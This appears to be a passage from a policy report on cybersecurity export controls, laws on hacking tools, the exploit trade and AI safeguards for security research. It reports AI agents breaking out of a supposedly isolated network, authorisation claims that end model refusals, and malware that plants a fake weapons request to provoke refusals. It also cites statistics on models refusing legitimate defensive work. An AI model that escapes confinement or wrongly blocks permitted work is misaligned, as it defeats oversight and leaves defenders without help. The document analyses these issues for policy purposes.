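The United States put the revised controls into effect in March 2022, more than eight years after agreeing to the original ones. The rule formally requires a licence for most exports of these tools and then removes the requirement for most customers through an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, or ACE. In outline, ACE works like this for a company selling a controlled testing tool:

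| Customer | Does ACE allow the sale without a licence? |
| --- | --- |
| A private company in most countries | Yes |
| A private company in China or another country on the stricter lists | Only for disclosing flaws or responding to incidents, or if it is a bank, insurer, medical institution or US subsidiary |
| A government body in any of a longer list of countries, which includes Israel and Taiwan | No, with narrow exceptions |
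| Anyone in an embargoed country | No |
| Anyone the seller has reason to know will attack a system without its owner's permission | No |

The last row adds the consent test that the definition of intrusion software lacks, and the seller must consider any warning signs. Testing tools that use encryption usually fall under separate encryption rules with their own exception, which left a loophole. According to Mayer Brown (2022), BIS added the same test to that exception in May 2022.

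In Export Compliance Daily's *Revisions Needed to Limit Impact of New BIS Cybersecurity Controls, Industry Says* (2021), an industry association calls this version a "substantial" improvement on the 2015 draft. But Microsoft objected that a "government end user" includes anyone acting on a government's behalf, and that a company may be unable to tell which participants in routine security work are doing so.

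BIS estimated that the rule would produce 170 more licence applications a year, at a total cost of $2,520, assuming half an hour of paperwork per application at $30 an hour. The estimate leaves out the cost of having a lawyer decide whether a tool is covered, and of any sale or collaboration that a company abandons to avoid the question.

### Whether the controls stopped harmful sales

The best-documented test is Hacking Team, a company in Milan that sold spyware to governments. From October 2014 to April 2015 it needed Italian approval for each sale outside Europe. Motherboard's *Hacking Team Has Lost Its License to Export Spyware* reports that the company's chief executive worried at the time that the new Wassenaar rules could hamper business.

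Then Italy gave the company a general licence. According to Help Net Security's *Hacking Team’s global export license revoked*, it could sell to 46 countries without further approval, including Azerbaijan, Bahrain and Egypt. That summer somebody broke into the company's systems, and the leaked files revealed sales to some of the world's most authoritarian states. Italy revoked the general licence in spring 2016. Privacy International's *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities* links the decision to the leak and to the strain on Italy's relations with Egypt after an Italian student was tortured and killed there.

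After the revocation, Hacking Team could still sell within the European Union without a licence, and its spokesman said it expected approval for sales elsewhere, according to *Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed* (2016). Italy could legally have blocked sales to Egypt in 2015, but officials chose not to until a leak embarrassed them. No public record of the case identifies a sale that the controls prevented.

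Bromley and Maletta are more positive about export controls in general. They credit controls and sanctions with "significant results", partly because licence applications create a record of who sells what to whom, and because governments can prosecute sellers who evade the process. These are real benefits, but a refused licence doesn't prove that the customer went without spyware. Bromley and Maletta counted 188 companies that make surveillance tools, in 31 countries. The 43 states that have promised to use export controls against abuses contain 68% of these companies, and about 60 are elsewhere.

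The controls are also hard to update. The Wassenaar Arrangement's members decide by consensus, and Russia has blocked several proposals since its invasion of Ukraine. Bromley and Maletta therefore expect little from the Arrangement in the near future and look instead to smaller groups of states and the European Union. They recommend that the EU find out whether companies now offer spyware as an online service and how member states regulate it.

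### Criminal laws on tools

Export controls regulate companies that sell abroad, but a criminal who writes a tool and uses it at home never needs a licence. Many countries therefore make it a crime to produce or supply hacking tools. The main model is Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime. Four versions of the offence separate testers from criminals in somewhat different ways:

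| Law | Which tools | What the person must intend or know |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Budapest Convention, Article 6 | Devices, including programs, designed or adapted primarily for computer crime | That someone will use the tool for such a crime |
| EU directive on attacks against information systems (2013), Article 7 | Programs designed or adapted primarily for computer crime | The same |
| German Criminal Code, section 202c | Programs whose purpose is to spy on or intercept data | That the act prepares such an offence |
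| UK Computer Misuse Act, section 3A | Any article, including any program or data | That someone will use it for a computer crime or, for a supplier, merely that such use is likely |

The Convention expressly protects authorised testing and lets countries opt out of most of the offence. It also covers possession with criminal intent, which the EU directive leaves to member states.

Germany's version worried researchers when it took effect in 2007, because the "purpose" of a program is hard to determine from its code. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court read the section narrowly. A program that criminals could use is covered only if its maker developed or altered it for crime and that aim is outwardly apparent, for instance from how the maker advertises it.

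The British law is riskier for anyone who publishes tools, because someone who posts a good scanner online may well believe that a stranger will misuse it, even while hoping that nobody does. Under their guidance, prosecutors consider whether the tool is widely available and has legitimate uses. This reduces the risk, but guidance is easier to change than a statute.

Intent is easiest to prove against people who sell tools to criminals. In 2017 a London court jailed a young man who had built and rented out a service for knocking websites offline, which customers had used for about 1.7 million attacks. In such cases, prosecutors can use payment and customer records to show what the service was for. A penetration tester with a signed contract has equally good evidence of a lawful purpose. A hobbyist who downloads a tool out of curiosity has no such evidence either way, and has to rely on the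 prosecutor's judgment.

Section 4 of the White House's June 2026 order is narrower and targets only use. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers or to commit further crimes once inside. It relies on existing laws against identity fraud, computer fraud and wire fraud, and makes no one liable for writing or possessing a tool.

That spares toolmakers, including volunteers, but it gives police fewer grounds to act before a break-in, and they may be unable to reach an attacker abroad afterwards. Neither approach works well for break-ins like the one at Hugging Face, where there may be no intent to prove.

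### AI agents, prompt files and weights

An AI penetration-testing agent combines a model with a harness built for attacking systems, and many of these harnesses are open source. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) compares such agents with older tools like Metasploit. Metasploit offers a fixed set of exploits, and its operator picks the target and has to understand the results. An agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, may act differently each time, and requires much less skill from its user.

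The American export rules predate these agents, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022) suggest how they would apply. The answers put exploits themselves outside the new controls. They also exclude any software or technology that is publicly available, and they don't treat running a testing tool from a server in the United States as an export. Applied to AI, that reasoning gives roughly these results:

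| Item | Published free online | Sold or sent abroad privately |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent built to create or command intrusion software | Not controlled | Probably controlled, though ACE would cover most customers |
| General coding agent that can also write exploits | Not controlled | Probably not, since nobody specially designed it for intrusion |
| Prompt file | Not controlled | Possibly, if it explains how to develop intrusion software |
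| Weights fine-tuned to write exploits | Not controlled | Unclear |
| Exploit that the agent writes | Not controlled | Not controlled by these entries |

It is unclear whether these controls cover model weights, because weights are neither ordinary code nor written instructions. In January 2025 the Commerce Department listed the weights of the largest closed models as "technology", but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. If fine-tuned weights count as technology for developing intrusion software, a company would need a licence or an exception to send them abroad privately, but not to publish them online.

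The answer about servers is also hard to reconcile with the Commerce Department's June 2026 order on Fable 5. Fable's foreign customers were giving the instructions themselves, whereas the answer concerns a tester working for foreign clients, but it is still odd to regulate a chatbot more strictly than a tool made for breaking into computers.

Criminal law covers more of these items. The British offence applies to "data" as well as programs, so it can cover a prompt file or a set of weights if the defendant had the required intent or belief. A prompt may be the best evidence of intent, since it can name the victim and describe the crime. The Convention and the EU directive require that the tool be designed or adapted primarily for crime. This excludes most published testing agents but could include a version that somebody has altered and marketed to criminals.

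The hardest case is a tool that becomes more dangerous after its release. Happe and colleagues imagine a toolmaker who adds good safeguards to an agent, and a user who then plugs in a stronger model that gets around them. The code hasn't changed, and the toolmaker could not have foreseen the new ability. They argue that this weakens the case for blaming the toolmaker, and laws based on intent would usually lead to the same conclusion. But the British test could still cover a toolmaker who keeps offering the agent after learning that gangs use it, because the toolmaker may by then believe that further misuse is likely.

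### Criminal use of testing tools

Criminals were using security testers' tools long before AI agents existed. Pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that imitates an intruder, became popular with ransomware gangs. In 2023 Microsoft and the program's owner, Fortra, got an American court order against servers running such copies. They linked ransomware associated with these copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. In June 2024 a police operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency reported 690 internet addresses used with unlicensed copies to hosting companies, which took down 593 of them within a week.

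Fortra vets its customers, but vetting didn't stop attackers from using leaked copies. The court order and the police operation disrupted attackers without banning the product, so licensed testers could keep using it.

Attackers now use AI agents too. Happe and colleagues cite JadePuffer, from July 2026, as the first documented ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model. They also cite a case in which someone used an open-source harness to hack Thailand's finance ministry. The red-teaming frameworks that the NCSC saw attackers using in the autumn are further evidence that tools made for testers quickly reach criminals. These cases don't show how many attacks would have failed without the public tools, since a capable gang can build its own harness or have a model write one.

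Requiring agents to ask a human before each dangerous step would do little to stop such attackers. Happe and colleagues point out that the requirement protects a well-meaning tester from accidents, but that a criminal can approve every step.

### Why defenders build attacking agents

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, argue that defenders can't leave such agents to criminals. Their argument starts from the economics of an attack. If each attempt costs *c*, succeeds with probability *p* and earns *v* when it succeeds, attacking pays whenever

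*p* × *v* > *c*.

Suppose a break-in at a small clinic is worth $5,000. An attacker who spends $4,600 on skilled labour for each attempt must succeed 92% of the time to break even. An attempt with GLM-5.2 on AISI's simulated network cost $46, and at that price the attacker breaks even by succeeding just under 1% of the time. Attackers who use agents can therefore profit even from small clinics when most attempts fail.

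Safeguards fail against anyone who controls an open-weight model, so Zhuo and colleagues conclude that defenders need agents that attack as criminals' agents would. Defenders would then learn which flaws an attacker could really exploit and could repair those first. The researchers acknowledge that criminals might avoid unreliable agents, but expect falling costs to make the agents worth using anyway. They were writing in February 2026, and the attacks since then support their view.

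Their proposed limits are harder to accept as they stand. They want to release attacking agents in stages according to measured ability, confine them to audited and isolated test networks, and use what the agents learn to train separate models that only defend. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face from a network that was supposed to be isolated, so isolation needs outside checks. A model that only defends is difficult to build because it still has to find flaws. Strict confinement would also rule out the most useful test for a clinic, an authorised attack on its real systems, with their forgotten passwords and missing updates.

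A better rule for agents run as an online service would require the company to check consent before an attack starts. The company could have the customer place a code on the target system, as website owners already do to get security certificates, and limit the agent to systems checked this way. This wouldn't stop someone with stolen administrator access, and anyone could delete the check from an open-source agent. But paid services could meet this duty, and volunteers who publish free tools would be liable only if they meant to help criminals.

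## Controlling the sale and publication of exploits

The export rules on hacking tools leave out exploits themselves, although a zero-day exploit can sell for millions of dollars. The main buyers are governments that want to secretly break into phones or foreign networks. Researchers also publish many exploits for free, usually after the software's maker has released a fix. Rules on sales and rules on publication affect different people, and AI changes the argument for each.

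### What buyers pay for

Independent researchers, small specialist firms and defence contractors sell exploits, either directly to governments and spyware companies or through brokers. *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) cites a British intelligence estimate that about 100 countries have bought commercial hacking tools or services.

Published prices are easy to misread because they apply to different things. Ellis (2026), in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, separates four:

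| What the buyer gets | Usual buyer | A known price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A report of a flaw | The software's maker | Up to $2 million from Apple (2025), if the report shows a full chain of exploits |
| A working exploit for one flaw | Brokers, and firms that combine exploits | Rarely public |
| A chain of exploits that takes over a device | Governments | Up to $7 million for an iPhone and $5 million for an Android phone, offered by the broker Crowdfense (2024) |
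| Access to the target's data | Intelligence services, surveillance companies | $10,000 to $75,000 per email account, charged by the Chinese company i-Soon |

Buyers pay the most for exploit chains that work reliably on current devices, need no click from the victim and leave few traces. Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, stress that buyers also pay for exclusivity. The Letterbox script works, but it gives access to the systems of only a few hundred clinics, so a broker would probably offer little for it.

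Buyers usually can't inspect an exploit before paying, because seeing it would reveal how it works. Sellers risk losing the exploit's entire value if the software's maker fixes the flaw before the sale. *Introducing the Half-Day* (d'Antoine, 2026) describes both problems from inside the industry.

Bug bounties, the rewards that software makers pay for private reports of flaws, compete with this market. Google paid researchers more than $17 million in 2025, over 40% more than the year before, according to Pesoli and colleagues. That total is less than Crowdfense's top price for three iPhone exploit chains. But a bounty pays quickly, and the researcher doesn't have to keep the exploit working as the product changes.

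Small projects struggle to run bounties now that AI can write the reports. The curl project stopped paying for reports on February 1, 2026, after receiving many that described invented flaws. Stenberg (2026) says in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* that the reports have since become much better but still arrive in large numbers, and that some are duplicates because several people run the same tools.

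### An insider who sold to a Russian broker

According to Uren (2025), Peter Williams worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency until the mid-2010s, then joined one of the firms that became L3Harris Trenchant, an American defence contractor that develops exploits. As Trenchant's general manager, he stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to Operation Zero, a Russian broker whose customers include the Russian government. Trenchant had meant to sell the components only to the US government and selected allies.

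He pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets in October 2025. On February 24, 2026, a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release. He also had to forfeit $1.3 million, a house, watches and jewellery, and the court scheduled a restitution hearing for May. The US Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* puts his employer's loss at $35 million and the sale price at "up to $4 million". His contracts with the broker also promised him periodic payments for follow-on support.

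The case shows that a government can punish an insider severely, but the charges depended on theft, and a researcher who finds a flaw alone and sells it to the same broker hasn't stolen anything. Rules on who may buy from whom wouldn't have stopped Williams, because he worked for an approved supplier. Limiting how many exploits one manager can copy and requiring a second person to approve each transfer might have stopped him.

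Sanctions cover part of that gap. On the day of the sentence, the US Treasury and State Departments sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and several associates. This was the first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law against stealing American trade secrets (Baker McKenzie, 2026). MeriTalk reports that Operation Zero had also offered rewards for exploits of American software. An American who sells an exploit to Operation Zero now risks prosecution, even if the exploit is the seller's own work.

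But the broker and its main customers are in Russia, and it paid Williams in cryptocurrency, which doesn't have to pass through a bank. Sanctions are more effective against firms that need Western banks, investors or suppliers. In 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to the Israeli spyware makers NSO Group and Candiru and to companies in Russia and Singapore that it accused of trafficking in exploits. In 2024 the Treasury sanctioned the spyware group Intellexa. Such measures make it harder for a company to operate, but its staff can start another one elsewhere.

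### Governments as regulators and customers

Britain and France started the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to agree on rules for commercial hacking tools and services. Its code for governments followed in April 2025. According to the French Foreign Ministry, 21 governments supported it at first, and 27 have now done so. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) is voluntary. Several of its provisions bear on the exploit trade:

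- Export licences should name a specific user and a lawful purpose, and officials should consider the risk of repression.
- Governments should look for ways to exclude irresponsible sellers from public contracts.
- They should consider prosecutions, financial sanctions and travel bans against people who profit from misuse.
- They should try to keep their own hackers from misusing their skills after leaving government service.
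- They should define a process for deciding what to do with vulnerabilities they discover.

Licensing is the hardest of these to apply to a bare exploit, which the Wassenaar list doesn't cover. *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* (Brockmann, 2026) advises the code's supporters on how far existing controls can reach. America's process for reviewing vulnerabilities allows exceptions for flaws covered by agreements with private suppliers, so a seller can make secrecy a condition of the sale.

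Purchasing rules could achieve more. Clingendael's *Curbing the proliferation of commercial spyware starts at the demand-side* argues for starting with the governments that buy spyware. Suppose a company earns $80 million a year from governments that refuse to buy from sellers whose spyware is abused, and $20 million from governments that spy on journalists. It would lose money by keeping the second group, but if the figures were reversed, it would earn more by keeping them and losing the first. The United States has had such a rule since March 2023, when an executive order barred its agencies from using commercial spyware that threatens national security or that foreign governments have misused.

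However, many of the buyers are governments, which would have to restrain themselves. Freedom House found that at least 19 of the 48 governments it has identified as pursuing dissidents abroad use commercial spyware. Israel and India, where important suppliers are based, have not joined the Pall Mall Process, and the process doesn't cover tools that governments build themselves. Panagiotopoulos quotes Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN human rights expert, who thinks the process encourages the use of spyware by treating it as normal. Supporters of the process can reply that governments were buying these tools anyway, and that the talks led some governments to discuss their own use of them for the first time.

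In November 2026, 14 governments endorsed a second set of guidelines, this one for companies. *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* (Martin, 2026) lists the United States, Germany, Italy and Japan among the 14. Under the guidelines, companies should vet customers and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk, but they face no penalty if they don't. The campaign group Access Now had wanted the guidelines to require a way to switch tools off remotely, according to *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026). Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center told Starks that nobody has a clear way to track what countries do under either set of guidelines. Without such tracking, a government can endorse both sets and keep buying hacking tools as before.

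### How long an exploit stays secret

A secret exploit loses most of its value when somebody else finds the flaw and reports it. Two studies from 2017 estimated how often this happened before AI. RAND studied a private collection of zero-day exploits and put the rate at about 5.7% a year. *Taking Stock*, by Herr, Schneier and Morris, examined more than 4,300 flaws, mostly from browsers and other open-source software, and found that 15% to 20% were independently rediscovered within a year. Much of the difference may come from the kinds of flaws studied, since a flaw that someone reports to the software's maker is probably easier to find than one that experts chose to keep.

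If the yearly rate is *r* and stays constant, the share still secret after *t* years is

(1 − *r*)^*t*.

A chain fails sooner because repairing one flaw can break it. If it needs three flaws and their discoveries are independent, the exponent is 3*t*.

| Yearly rediscovery rate | Single flaws still secret after two years | Three-flaw chains intact after two years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.7% (RAND) | 89% | 70% |
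| 15% to 20% (Herr and colleagues) | 64% to 72% | 26% to 38% |
| 50% (assumed) | 25% | 2% |

A buyer with 100 exploits that each use one flaw would have 89 still secret after two years at RAND's rate, and 25 at the assumed rate.

A higher rate could also make reporting flaws to the vendor pay better than selling them. Suppose a broker offers $5 million for a three-flaw iPhone chain, spreads the payments evenly over two years, and stops paying if the chain stops working. The seller can expect about $4.2 million at RAND's rate but only $1.2 million at 50%, which is less than Apple's top bounty of $2 million. The expected payment equals the bounty at a rate of about 31% a year. This assumes that Apple doesn't cut its bounties as reports become more common.

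Faster rediscovery doesn't necessarily shrink the trade, though. An agency that wants ten working single-flaw exploits at all times would have to replace one about every 20 months at RAND's rediscovery rate, and about seven a year if the rate were 50%. It would pay less for each exploit but buy more of them. It would also have a reason to use each one quickly and on more targets, before somebody else finds the flaw.

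### Rediscovery and prices in 2026

D'Antoine calls an exploit a "half-day" if the software's maker doesn't know about the flaw but AI models are already searching the software intensively. She thinks such an exploit still has value but that buyers should expect it to expire early. She gives no measured rate of rediscovery, and the tests published in 2026 gave conflicting results on how often models find the same flaws.

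Mitchell (2026) reports in *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* that the security company Echo ran Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3 on three open-source projects with the same harness. After checking, 121 possible flaws remained. One was found by all three models, 20 by two and 100 by only one. The overlap is larger than the title suggests, because 43 of the 143 findings, counted model by model, also appeared on another model's list. A flaw found by one model therefore had a 30% chance of also being found by at least one of the other two.

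AISLE got a much higher figure with cheaper models. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could rediscover 95 flaws that AISLE's own system had found. The best of ten small models found 65 of them in four attempts, and together the ten found 85. But the researchers told the models which files to examine, usually a few hundred lines or more, so this wasn't a full search. The models did worst on programs written in C, where the median model found 14 of 45 flaws, compared with about 20 of 24 in JavaScript. Brokers pay most for browser and phone exploits, and much of the code in browsers and phones is in C or its relative C++, so these exploits are probably among the slowest to be rediscovered.

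*Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) supports that caution. When told the right file, GPT-5.5 found two of six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and Kimi K2 found none. None of these tests measures a yearly rediscovery rate, which depends on how many people are searching and how often they try. In AISLE's test, each model found 12 to 20 more flaws with four attempts than with one. A rate of 50% is therefore plausible for web applications that many people scan, but nobody has shown it for phones.

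Searching for flaws is also getting cheaper. *The falling cost of a hack*, by the security company Xint, reports that none of the public models Xint tried in May could find a critical flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. One found it for $43 in July, and another test in September cost $4.24. Xint sells such searches, and it chose the one flaw it tested. An attacker who finds a flaw in that engine is also still a long way from a reliable exploit chain that escapes the browser's sandbox.

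That difference is why Pesoli and colleagues don't expect the price of a chain to fall to the cost of running a model. AISLE's *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* goes further and takes rising broker prices as proof that discovery isn't becoming a commodity. The top price was $1.5 million in 2016, and by 2024 Crowdfense was offering several times that. But those prices predate the models that can write browser exploits, so they can't show how AI has affected the market since. They also rose partly because phones and browsers became harder to attack.

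### Publishing exploits for free

Researchers publish proof-of-concept code, a working demonstration of a flaw, for practical reasons. A clinic's technician could run the Letterbox script to check that the new version blocks the attack. Companies that make scanners can write detection rules from the code, and a software maker finds it harder to dismiss a flaw that anyone can reproduce. The code also saves attackers work when they target a clinic that hasn't installed the fix.

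This conflict intensified in March 2021 on GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site. Attackers were breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers on a large scale, and many organisations had not yet installed Microsoft's fixes when a researcher posted proof-of-concept code for the attack. GitHub removed it within hours. Researchers objected that the site hosted many exploits for other companies' products and seemed to be protecting its owner.

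GitHub proposed new rules in April, asked for comments and adopted a revised version in June. The policy expressly allows exploit code for research but forbids using GitHub to directly support unlawful attacks, for instance by delivering malware to victims. GitHub may restrict access to exploit code during an active, widespread attack that relies on the site, and the code's author can appeal. The policy mostly regulates how people use the platform, so it is easier to justify than a ban on a type of code, though GitHub still decides what counts as an attack.

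Evidence on whether publication causes attacks is mixed. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Bilge and Dumitraş studied 18 zero-days in data from millions of computers and found that attacks increased by up to 100,000 times after the flaws became public. In *Improving Vulnerability Remediation Through Better Exploit Prediction* (2019), Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues found no correlation between when exploit code was published and when attacks began. Only about half of the 4,183 exploited flaws they studied had published exploit code.

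The findings are compatible because Bilge and Dumitraş measured the effect of disclosing a flaw, which often happens without any exploit code. Neither study shows what would have happened if researchers had kept their code private. Serious flaws attract both researchers and criminals, so a flaw with published code might have drawn many attacks anyway.

AI makes withholding exploit code less of an obstacle to attackers. The Firefox experiment showed that a model can write an exploit from a published fix, and attackers have since done something similar. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) describes how one operator's agents, using a cheap open-weight model, wrote exploits for two flaws in a print-management program four days after the flaws were disclosed and broke into 395 organisations. A ban on publishing exploits would leave that method available to attackers, while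 defenders whose hosted models refuse to write exploits would lose the code they use for testing. A short voluntary delay in publishing exploits after a fix is released still makes sense for flaws that are hard for models to exploit.

### Buying access, or nothing at all

A rule on exploit sales applies only when a seller transfers an exploit to a buyer. I-Soon's customers paid for the contents of an email account and may never have seen an exploit. AI agents make that kind of service easier to offer, because the company can keep the model and the exploit on its own machines and deliver only the stolen data. Sanctions and purchasing rules can still cover the company if they define the product to include unauthorised access as well as code.

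Someone with a capable open-weight model may not need to buy exploits. A ransomware gang that can use one to produce an exploit for a clinic's unpatched software overnight has no reason to contact a broker, and investigators have no sales record to follow. Controls on the trade will therefore have the most effect on the expensive exploit chains that governments use against phones, as long as models can't build those cheaply, and the least effect on attacks on small organisations.

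## Effects on security researchers and open-source security tools

Rules that hinder attackers can also hinder the people who find and fix security flaws, depending on what the rules regulate. Reporting duties for AI developers and limits on chips have little effect on these people. Controls on tools and exploits create legal risks for researchers, and restrictions on models interrupt their daily work.

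### Blocked requests

techtipsy's blog post *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) describes how, in November 2026, an engineer asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to look for easy security improvements in the engineer's own product. Claude Code found an oversight that needed a one-line fix, much like Letterbox's missing check, but the safeguards blocked the repair. The post also complains that Claude won't help check whether a public exploit would work against the author's own services. Under Anthropic's published categories for Fable 5, the safeguards are meant to block that exploit check but blocked the repair by mistake.

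In TechCrunch's *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026), the security specialist Matt Suiche describes a similar mistake, in which merely asking Fable for secure code triggers the safeguards. The request then goes to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, which answers it instead. Suiche spoke in June, before Anthropic added the classifier that flags harmless coding and debugging more often. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, Anthropic's early data showed that fewer than 5% of sessions were switched to the weaker model in this way. That average includes people who never mention security, so the rate for people like Suiche must be higher.

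The most detailed measurement of refusals comes from a competition in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,390 of the students' requests to AI models, all legitimate. The models refused 12.2%, counting vague answers as refusals. They never refused to analyse logs, but they refused 34.3% of requests about malware and 43.8% of requests to harden a system, which means changing its settings to make it harder to break into.

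The models refused 21.8% of the requests in which students said they had permission and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the mention of permission from the same requests, refusals fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the claim itself caused some refusals. Perhaps the models had learned that attackers often pretend to be authorised. Judging by the percentages, only about 135 requests mentioned permission, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

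Suiche suspected that Fable's classifiers react to keywords. Campbell and colleagues tested a similar idea on their three models by trying to predict which requests the models would refuse. Given one refused request and one answered request, a predictor based only on whether each contained attack terms or a claim of permission picked out the refused one 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A predictor based on a numerical summary of each request's full meaning was right 83% of the time. If classifiers behave the same way, shortening the list of forbidden words won't help defenders much, because their requests resemble attackers' requests in meaning.

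The three models date from 2024, and newer ones handle the easy cases better. In *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026), eight models answered nearly all of 50 plainly benign security requests, but their answers to 50 ambiguous ones varied. Much professional security work is ambiguous in this way.

### Fifty harmless requests for each malicious one

When malicious requests are rare, even an accurate classifier can block more harmless requests than malicious ones. Suppose 0.1% of a million requests to a model are malicious, and its classifier blocks 99% of those and 5% of the rest. It would block 990 malicious requests and 49,950 harmless ones.

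| | Malicious | Harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Received | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Blocked | 990 | 49,950 |
| Answered | 10 | 949,050 |

If *p* is the malicious share of all requests, *t* the share of malicious requests that the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless requests that it flags, the malicious share of blocked requests is

*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Here, only 1.9% of flagged requests are malicious, so about 50 harmless requests are flagged for each malicious one. Catching every malicious request would stop only ten more, while halving the false-alarm rate would spare almost 25,000 harmless requests.

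The blocking may still be worthwhile. If each wrong block wastes $5 of somebody's time, the total is about $250,000, or $252 for each malicious request stopped. A break-in at one clinic would cost far more. But if an attacker can take the same request to an open-weight model, the block delays the attack by only a few minutes. The $5 figure also leaves out the cost of flaws that stay unfixed because a blocked defender gave up.

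Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes a retuned classifier that lets many more benign biology requests through. Benign and malicious hacking requests may be harder to tell apart, since a maintainer and an attacker can need the same exploit.

Wrongly blocking security work does much more harm during an attack. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, it wanted to use models to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but they blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. The company then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving its systems.

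Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, points out that hosting open models is Hugging Face's business and that most victims couldn't switch models as quickly. He advises security teams to track how often their model refuses requests and to keep another one ready. That is good advice for a bank, but Letterbox's clinics have nobody to do this work. Hugging Face recommends the same preparation and says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

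Attackers have also begun to provoke refusals deliberately. *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (Markovic, 2026) reports that a malicious script contained a fake request for help with a nuclear weapon. An AI system checking the script for malware may refuse to continue because of that request, so a safety filter can help hide malware. The security company ESET describes the tactic in WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker*.

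### Who gets vetted access

Anyone can claim to have permission, so the claim is poor evidence whether or not a model accepts it. Developers therefore check users' identities and employers. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) describes 400 attacks by four models that were told they were doing an authorised penetration test. Any refusals ended after at most one reminder that the test was authorised. The students had the opposite experience, but the two studies used different models, and only the 400-attack study repeated the claim after a refusal.

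Those checks favour people who work for established organisations:

- An independent researcher can get only the first of Anthropic's three tiers, which doesn't cover writing exploits or testing clients' systems. SecurityBrief reports that individuals can verify themselves with OpenAI, though OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* offered more permissive models by invitation.
- A small firm can apply for the higher tiers but may lose a contract while it waits, and a new one may lack the required evidence of past work.
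- A student needs a paid plan, since Anthropic excludes free accounts. Most students also have no professional record to show.
- A researcher outside the United States can qualify and still lose access overnight, as the June export order showed.

When that order took effect, dozens of security leaders warned that it could weaken American defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, said it set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research". His claim turned out to be too strong, since the government lifted the order within three weeks and American companies still offer models for defensive work.

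Applicants also give up some confidentiality. *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude*, an older description of Anthropic's programme, says participants must let the company keep their data, though they may separate this work from the rest. A stored conversation about an unrepaired flaw is valuable to a thief. *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian summary of a TechCrunch report, says that for this reason the broker Crowdfense prefers to search for flaws with models on its own machines. Crowdfense sells exploits to governments, so its secrecy doesn't necessarily help the public, but a hospital's security team has the same worry.

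Vetted users don't always get what they were promised. Antipov reports complaints that the same request may get a full answer one day and a refusal the next. An employee of a smartphone parts maker that had no vetted access found the model nearly useless for finding flaws. Other researchers hardly noticed the filters, because they used AI only to understand unfamiliar code and looked for the flaws themselves.

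AI companies decide who gets access, though the government has a part in the highest tier. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes the admission of one security company, which can now advertise its access. A rival that waits longer loses business, and an AI developer that sells its own security software would have a reason to keep that rival waiting. Published criteria, written reasons for refusals and an outside appeal would limit this power without requiring a government to approve each researcher.

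The case for vetting users is that it is a rough substitute for the professional code that used to keep dangerous knowledge in check. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) compares hackers with doctors, who know how to poison people but rarely do it. Years of training give doctors a professional code along with the skill, whereas an AI model can give the ability to someone who has neither. Vetting is also better for defenders than blocking everyone, which would leave penetration testers with no lawful access to the best models.

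Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, prefers to give everyone access, monitor for abuse and respond quickly. He argues that defenders far outnumber attackers, and that attackers will mostly avoid hosted models, where staff can watch and block them. But Britain's NCSC found attackers buying access from illegal resellers, so some accept that risk. Saxe's approach suits abilities that open models already have, but with a much more capable model, a single unnoticed customer could do serious damage before anyone responded.

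### Legal protection for good-faith research

Researchers who have access to the right model can still be prosecuted, be sued or have their accounts closed. Four measures each address a different part of that risk.

| Measure | What it covers | Where it stands |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Justice Department policy (May 2022) | Tells federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main anti-hacking law | Internal guidance, which the department can change |
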